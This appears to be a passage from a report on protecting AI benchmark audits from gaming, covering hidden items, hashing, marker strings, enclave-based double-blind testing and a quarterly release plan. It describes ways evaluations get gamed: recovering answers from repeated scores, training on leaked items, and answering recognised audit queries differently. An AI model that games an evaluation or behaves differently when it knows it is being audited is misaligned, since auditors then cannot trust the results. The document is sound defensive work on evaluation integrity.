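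Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, compared several defences in one experiment. When an attacker repeatedly received plain scores on the same hidden set, the gap between its apparent and real performance reached about twice their theoretical limit in all 20 runs. The gap stayed below the limit when the auditor drew a fresh subset each time, used the Ladder, rounded the scores, or released only one score.

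### Comparing the practical measures

Each of the following measures protects against a different kind of failure, so an auditor will usually need several.

| Measure | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public practice items and hidden scored items | Training on the scored items before the audit | The provider logs the hidden items during the audit | Writing many more items |
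| Fresh items from a template | Memorising answers | The provider trains on the same template | Templates suit only some abilities |
| Publishing a hash of the items | Changing the items after seeing results | The auditor picks favourable items beforehand | Very low |
| Marker strings | Accidental training on the file | Copies circulate without the marker | Very low |
| Secure hardware | The provider seeing the prompts | Repeated scores reveal the answers | Legal work and code review |
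| Rounded or rationed scores | Working out answers from scores | The provider logs the prompts | Less detailed results |
| Regular replacement of items | A slow build-up of leaks | New items differ in difficulty | Continual writing and testing |

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for scoring in each language. MLCommons publishes each system's overall grade and its grades for 12 kinds of hazard. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and the makers then divided them. Anyone can download a demonstration set, but developers have to ask for the full practice set.

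Developers can also take an online practice test, which uses the private scoring system and a random sample of about half the full prompt set. MLCommons' *Technical Users* states that developers may not publish the results under the MLCommons name. If the sample includes official prompts, each practice run shows some of them to the developer's system.

MLCommons (2026) also keeps reserve prompts and is building a system to replace old ones. It plans to retire a prompt when its statistics get worse, for example when nearly every model passes it or it no longer separates good models from bad ones. The system will then identify the hazards with too few prompts left and request new ones. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, an outside framework, against a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks assessed. But that score predates the replacement system.

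AILuminate's thousands of dangerous requests would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges for providers to let them through. The provider then knows which queries belong to the audit and could answer them differently, even if the prompts were kept secret beforehand.

Templates produce new test items from a fixed rule. A template for adding two numbers between 10 and 99 can generate 8,100 questions, so memorising a few helps little. Mittal and Gupta used ARC-TGI, a set of generators for puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid turns into another. A provider can still practise on a template it knows, and templates are hard to write for questions about medical advice or subtle bias.

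A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single character gives a completely different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. An auditor can publish the hash of its hidden items before the test and the items later, so that anyone can confirm that the items have not changed. The auditor should add a long random string to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, people could guess a short question and check the guess against the hash.

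The timing has to be public too. Opoku and Banahene fixed their audit plans in advance and recorded the hashes in a local ledger, but they disclose that they got a public timestamp only after the audits, so an outsider can't verify that the plans came first. Their procedure also includes a deliberately bad candidate that must fail, to check that the audit can detect failure.

A marker string is a long random code placed in a test file. BIG-bench, the source of BIG-Bench Hard, includes one in its files so that developers can filter them out of training data. The marker can also help detect leakage, because a model that can complete the code has almost certainly seen the file or a copy. It mainly helps honest providers avoid training on the test items by accident, since anyone who wants to train on them can delete the marker.

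### Testing a secret model with secret prompts

Secure hardware allows a test in which the provider doesn't see the prompts and the auditor doesn't see the model's weights. The test runs in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

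1. The provider or the auditor starts an enclave on a cloud service. The chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a hash of all the software that is running.
2. Both sides check the hash against the software they expect.
3. The provider sends its weights and code to the enclave over an encrypted connection, and the auditor sends its prompts.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, with any secret parts hidden. The hidden parts may use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
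5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Trask and colleagues used this encrypted testing method to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. The encryption adds a computing overhead of less than 5%, but they identify legal agreements and code review as the main obstacles.

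The company's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper gives reasons to be more cautious. Some of Google's code was too difficult to rewrite with openly available components, so the auditor couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google's services also verified the signed hash. Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the checking process, although the method is meant to work without the auditor having to trust the model's owner.

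The test also used a single graphics processor, and larger models need many. The paper was written mostly by people who work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software. Still, the test is an advance on a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, which ran the small, openly available GPT-2 model on five test items.

A government body can offer something similar without special hardware. NIST's *FAQs* describe a programme called AITE, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on hidden data in an isolated environment. Developers have to trust NIST with their models.

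### A release plan for the 100 prompts

The provider in the running example has already run the 10,000-item benchmark, so those items can't serve as hidden ones. Someone else has to write new items and look after them. Suppose an independent custodian takes this on and plans one audit every three months. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Write and calibrate.** Commission 1,700 new items to the benchmark's specification. Run them on older open models, on the custodian's own computers, together with a random sample of the original benchmark. This shows whether the new items are easier or harder.
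2. **Commit.** Add a random string to each item, hash each one separately, and publish the 1,700 hashes with an independent timestamp.
3. **Divide.** Use a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as a later lottery draw, to pick 100 public items and four hidden batches of 400. Neither the custodian nor the provider can then choose a favourable set.
4. **Publish.** Release the 100 prompts with their expected answers, scoring rule and a marker string. The provider adds ten recorded answers to each prompt, as text without probabilities, with the dates and settings it used.
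5. **Audit.** The provider names one version of its model. The custodian tests it on the 100 public items and one hidden batch, and publishes the result whatever it is.

The custodian of the test set should publish the specification, the calibration results and the rules for retiring items. It should hold back the hidden items, their answers and the results for individual items. Any prompts from real conversations need differential privacy or a similar safeguard before release.

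A batch of 400 items gives a standard error of 2 points for a model that scores 80%. It also reduces the gap between public and hidden scores needed to suggest gaming, from 11.4 points to 9 for a model with a true score of 60%. The custodian should collect some of the answers through an ordinary customer account, in case the provider gives auditors a different model.

When to retire a batch depends on how the custodian uses it. If the custodian sends the prompts through a provider's API, it can use the batch for only one audit of that provider. It can publish the exact score, since there will be no second score to compare it with. Once it has tested any other providers on the same batch, it should release the items with their random strings. Anyone can then verify the audit, though a few months late, by checking the items against the hashes and marking the answers again.

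If the custodian uses an enclave it trusts, the prompts stay secret and it can use a batch several times. It should then round the scores to the nearest 2.5 points, which for 400 items matches the rounding that worked in Opoku and Banahene's tests. It should also release well under 40 scores for each batch, because their simple attack on 400 records recovered 64% of the labels from 40 exact scores.

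The custodian should retire an item at once if it proves faulty, if a copy appears online, or if a model can recite it. It should be more careful about retiring dangerous requests that every current model refuses. A system like the one MLCommons is building would tend to remove them, but they may still catch a later model that complies.

The custodian needs 1,600 new items a year for four audits. It could reserve 40 items in each batch for kinds of task that the specification doesn't mention, chosen from recent incidents, and report the score on them separately. With so few items, the standard error would be almost 8 points, too large to compare similar models. The main purpose of these items is to give the provider a reason to train for more than the published list.
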